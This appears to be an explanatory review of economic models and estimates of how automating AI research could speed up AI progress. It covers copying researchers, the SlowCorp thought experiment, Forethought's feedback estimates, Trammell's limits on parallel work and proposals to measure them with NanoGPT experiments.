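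λ may also fall as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, leaving the harder ones for later. In that case, even an accurate λ for a laboratory of 1,000 people would be too high for a million copies.

### Copying the best researcher

A company that hires a thousand more researchers can't expect them all to be as good as its best one. With AI, it could copy its best researcher, and each copy would be as good as the original.

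In Jones's equation, weaker researchers can always make up for lower quality with greater numbers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If Tadepalli is right, a laboratory may gain more from copying an excellent researcher than from any number of average ones.

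In his own model, AI can do only some research tasks and people must do the rest. Progress on one task can only partly make up for a lack of progress on another. Given the degree of substitution he assumes, if AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies raises research capacity at most 5.9-fold. If AI can do nine tenths, the limit is about 370-fold. A better AI that takes over more tasks can therefore raise capacity even when adding copies of the old one no longer does.

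The argument against mass duplication is that the first copy may supply most of the talent a project needs. If Radford's main contribution was to see that a certain kind of model was worth training, a second Radford would probably have seen the same thing. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, acknowledge that a few very good researchers may be very important while additional ones add much less. Trammell's example of a hundred Einsteins gives a similar reason to doubt the value of mass duplication.

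Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. A lab with 500 separate problems could give each one to a copy with excellent judgment, which no human lab can do. If the lab's work depends on a single decision about what to build next, it needs that judgment only once, and the other 499 copies can help only by carrying out the decision.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the effect of automation by comparing three companies and imagining a slowdown instead of a speedup. Most people find it hard to say how much a laboratory would gain if its staff worked 50 times as fast, but easier to imagine how much it would lose if they were 50 times slower.

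| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | A normal mix | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work at 50 times human speed. Each company can use the same total computation, so the comparison is about the effect of labour.

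Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, they argue, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about 20 times.

They allow for the declining value of extra staff by making the second increase (50-fold, from 4,000 to 200,000 people) much larger than the first (fivefold, from 800 to 4,000). This is roughly like assuming that λ is 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second. The two increases then have almost the same effect, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2.

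The two steps may differ in other ways. People need time to get started, so a week is probably worth less than a fiftieth of a year. SlowCorp's 800 people also cannot make good use of 500 million chips in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would lose most of the crop but a hundred times as much would barely help. They doubt that this mismatch between staff and chips matters much for AI, because the field has kept progressing while its computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years.

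A commenter replied that the bottleneck may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which has not grown in the same way. If so, past growth in computation does not show that the field can adapt to any mix of staff and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. They estimated that this would give up a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress, which a company working 20 times as fast could soon recover.

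The thought experiment is most useful against people who think that slow staff would badly hurt a laboratory but fast staff would hardly help it. They need to explain why humans already happen to think almost fast enough. But the tenfold figure is a guess about a kind of company that has never existed.

### Five researchers' estimates

Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five AI researchers in March 2024 for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). All were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine a similar scenario, in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, so they would supply 900 times as much cognitive labour.

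The five estimated AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said experiments were already waiting for available chips, so having more ideas to test would not help enormously.

The interviewees saw several ways to learn more from the same chips. AI researchers could catch subtle mistakes before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and read the entire research literature. They could also run many more small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than the run. But small models may give misleading results. One researcher said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2.

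The sample was very small, with only five people, and the interviewers found them through their own contacts. Forethought says they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their answers also depended on how the interviewers asked the question. According to Davidson and Houlden, the average (geometric mean) was 5 when the interviewers asked for the total speedup, but 14 when they asked about each source of improvement separately.

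Davidson and Houlden combine these answers with other estimates, including one from a formula in which cognitive labour and experimental computation each have an exponent of 0.5. In this formula, working 30 times as fast multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. With λ = 0.6, 30 copies multiply it by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8. Together, the two effects make software progress about 15 times as fast. To be cautious, Davidson and Houlden use a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

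### When progress speeds itself up

In a fully automated laboratory, better AI software also means more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson and Houlden work out when it would do so. They hold computation fixed and assume that the amount of AI labour is proportional to the quality of the software, *A*. If α is the exponent on labour, then

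growth rate ∝ *A*^(λα − β).

Growth accelerates if λα is larger than β, because each improvement then adds more to research than it takes away by using up easy ideas. Davidson and Houlden write this condition as

*r* = λα/β > 1.

Put another way, *r* is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles.

Their middle values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so *r* is 1.2. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.05), or about 97%, as long as the previous one. If β were 0.375 instead, *r* would be 0.8 and each doubling would take about 5% longer than the last.

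The estimate of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments.

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Past improvements in training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Other improvements add to those from the main training run | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by 2030 | 1.2 |

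Small changes to these guesses could reverse the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden double *r* in the second step as a compromise between a factor of 1.7, from simple machine-learning experiments, and a factor of 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and left the other steps unchanged, the final *r* would be about 1.0, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down. They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations.

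They also assume that software can improve only up to a ceiling, and that *r* falls towards 0 as software approaches it. In about 60% of their simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace takes place within one year. In about 20%, at least ten years' worth does. They advise readers not to trust these results to more than one significant digit.

In the middle case, the initial jump in speed matters more than the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speedup reduces this to about 11 days. With a middle estimate for the ceiling too, *r* drops below 1 after about seven doublings, or less than three months, and progress begins to slow, though the laboratory still achieves a great deal that year.

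### Why experiments may set the pace

Anyone who expects a large speedup has to explain how faster researchers would get round slow experiments. Suppose that a researcher spends half of each project thinking and half waiting for results. If she thinks 30 times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30) = 1.9.

Davidson and Houlden's formula gives 5.5 for the same change in speed. Amdahl's law assumes she runs the same experiments as before, while their formula assumes she can use the extra thinking time to choose better ones.

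But choosing better ideas to test helps only up to a limit. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 ideas a week and one in 20 works. Researchers who could always pick the good ideas in advance would get 20 times as many successes from the same chips. Beyond that point, more researchers would add nothing unless they found ideas with larger effects or ways to run tests with less compute. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, by contrast, each doubling of labour speeds up progress by the same factor, however few chips each researcher has.

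The weight on labour, α, also affects whether progress accelerates. If α were one third instead of one half, with λ and β unchanged, *r* would fall from 1.2 to 0.8. Nobody has measured α well in a laboratory with abundant AI labour, because no such laboratory has existed long enough to provide the data.

AI could also help make more chips. In a separate analysis, Forethought estimates the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50% through software improvements alone, 65% through improvements in chip technology alone, and 80% through growth in chip production alone. These figures are subjective judgments. Factories take time to build, so increasing chip production would not immediately help a laboratory that is short of chips today.

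### Trammell's limit on parallel work

Research may have a maximum speed even when chips are plentiful, but Jones's equation doesn't include one. With λ = 0.4, 2.5 million times as many researchers would do a year's research in a day, and about 200 trillion times as many would do it in a minute. Trammell thinks such extrapolations are implausible, however small λ is, because today's tools allow only a certain amount of research to happen at once.

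He therefore adds parallelization technology to the equation, by which he means the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and combining research. In its simplest form, his idea is

effective effort = the smaller of research inputs and parallelization technology.

If a laboratory runs 10,000 agents but can coordinate only 1,000, it gets the effective effort of 1,000. Trammell gives Anthropic's software for agent teams as an example of a technology that raises the limit on coordination. He thinks the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why economists could leave parallelization technology out of their models.

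One reason for the limit is serial depth. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on many machines, asked a coding agent to improve a small model's training program through five-minute experiments. With 16 graphics processors (GPUs), the agent took about eight hours to reach a result that SkyPilot estimates would have taken about 72 hours if the experiments had run one after another. The agent could, for example, test six model widths at once and then concentrate on the best, but it had to see those results before planning the next round.

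A ninefold speedup with 16 GPUs fits Amdahl's law if about 95% of the work can run in parallel. It also fits a power law like the one in Jones's equation, with an exponent of 0.79. The two formulas give very different speedups for much larger numbers of GPUs.

| GPUs | Speedup under the power law | Speedup under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 38 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 238 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 1,479 | 19 |

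Under Amdahl's law, adding GPUs could never reduce the 72 hours to less than about three hours and 45 minutes. The figures come from a single company test with a simulated comparison, and they concern GPUs rather than researchers. They still show that measurements on small groups cannot support a forecast for 10,000 agents, because many different curves fit those measurements equally well.

Coordination is the other reason for the limit. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces people, because copies are easier to coordinate. Further gains depend on inventing better ways to coordinate, which is itself a research problem.

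### Three possible outcomes

What happens in the long run depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. Suppose that every time AI software doubles in quality, the laboratory gets four times as much research input. Suppose also that the growth rate is proportional to effective effort divided by the quality of the software, and that the first doubling takes a year. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

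| Parallelization technology per doubling of software | Growth rate per doubling | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 times as good | 2 times as high | 12 months, 6 months, 3 months … |
| 3 times as good | 1.5 times as high | 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months … |
| 2 times as good | Unchanged | 12 months each time |

In the first case, coordination never holds research back, and the usual models are right. The doubling times add up to two years, so in the model the software improves without limit within two years. In the second case, parallelization technology improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the software, and the explosion takes three years instead of two. In the third case, growth stays exponential and its rate never rises, however many agents the laboratory can run.

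The third case could still be very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar result based on generation time, the time AI needs to produce an improved successor. According to the paper, this time is very unlikely to shrink almost to zero. Growth would accelerate, then settle at a steady "machine-speed exponential" until AI approached a limit on how good it can get. If each generation took at least a week and was 10% better than the last, AI could still become about 142 times as good in a year.

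Trammell's model therefore does not rule out a dramatic speedup. He also mentions gains that do not depend on the number of AI researchers. Each one could become more intelligent, for example, and they presumably would not leave to start competing companies. His main point is that rapid past software progress is not enough to predict an explosion. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, his model rules out an explosion, as the usual models do. If software has improved faster, forecasters still need to know how quickly the limit on parallel work would rise.

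### How to measure the limit

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and seeing how far they get in a fixed time. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Starting every group from the same program would separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools raise those limits.

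In Wang and colleagues' comparison of agent teams, ten teams of ten were more successful than one team of 100. In Trammell's terms, splitting the large team was an easy improvement in parallelization technology. But Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of better coordination tools.

They also measured scores, which do not translate directly into λ. An extra point may be easy to gain at the start and almost impossible near the end. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same target would be better. If one agent takes 64 hours and 16 agents take 16 hours, the speedup is 4, so λ is 0.5. If 64 agents then take 14 hours, the speedup is only 4.6. A constant λ would give 8, so the group would be running into a limit.

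Researchers would also have to decide how many chips each group gets. On at least one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, each additional agent came with an additional GPU. In a software-driven explosion, however, more agents would have to share the same chips. A fair test would therefore run every group size twice, once with a fixed number of chips per agent and once with a fixed total.

The NanoGPT contest already provides much of what such an experiment needs. METR (2026) notes that its public records let researchers compare agents with people on work that resembles real AI research. In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and uses such figures to look for the budget at which people become better value than agents. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs of 18 models on a version of the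 contest, each lasting up to eight days. These runs compare models rather than numbers of agents, but someone could run larger groups of agents on the same test.

Trammell also suggests looking at past NanoGPT improvements. If two improvements work just as well without each other, different researchers could have found them at the same time. If the second works only after the first, they probably had to come in that order. This method would be cheaper than running large teams, but it would not show what people had to learn first to think of an improvement.

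An answer for NanoGPT might not apply to the largest models. Experiments on small models can take minutes, while a full training run for a leading model can take months. A group that works well on NanoGPT might spend most of its time waiting for results when it has to test ideas at full size.

### How strong the feedback is now

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) look beyond a single laboratory to model how progress in one area of research helps other areas and how economic growth pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other areas leads within six years to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes unlimited.

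They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This answers the objection that people would still have to do some of the work, but not Trammell's objection about how much work can happen at once. Links between areas could help with that too, if better simulators or faster chips from one area arrive quickly enough and let researchers in another run more tests in parallel.

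Tadepalli asks whether current trends are strong enough for software progress to sustain its own acceleration without more computation or human researchers. His two conditions are that, when total research effort doubles, the AI labour available from the same chips must more than double, and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research must also more than double. The laboratory has too little AI labour if the first condition fails, while failing the second leaves it with plenty of AI labour but held up by tasks that only people can do.

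He estimates that doubling research effort leads to 1.07 doublings of AI labour (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 doublings of the ceiling (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. AI labour is the tighter limit in 80% of them.

The 49% leaves out two important obstacles, which makes an explosion look more likely than it would in a fuller model. Tadepalli counts only the computation that runs AI researchers, not the computation for their experiments or for training new models. He also uses a constant λ, without Trammell's limit on parallel work.

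Tadepalli reports that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also distinguish AI that can do more tasks from AI that does the same tasks more cheaply. They focus on measuring the overall strength of the feedback, while he derives it from a model of individual tasks. His method needs more assumptions but can make better use of historical data.

The largest uncertainty in his result is how quickly AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.
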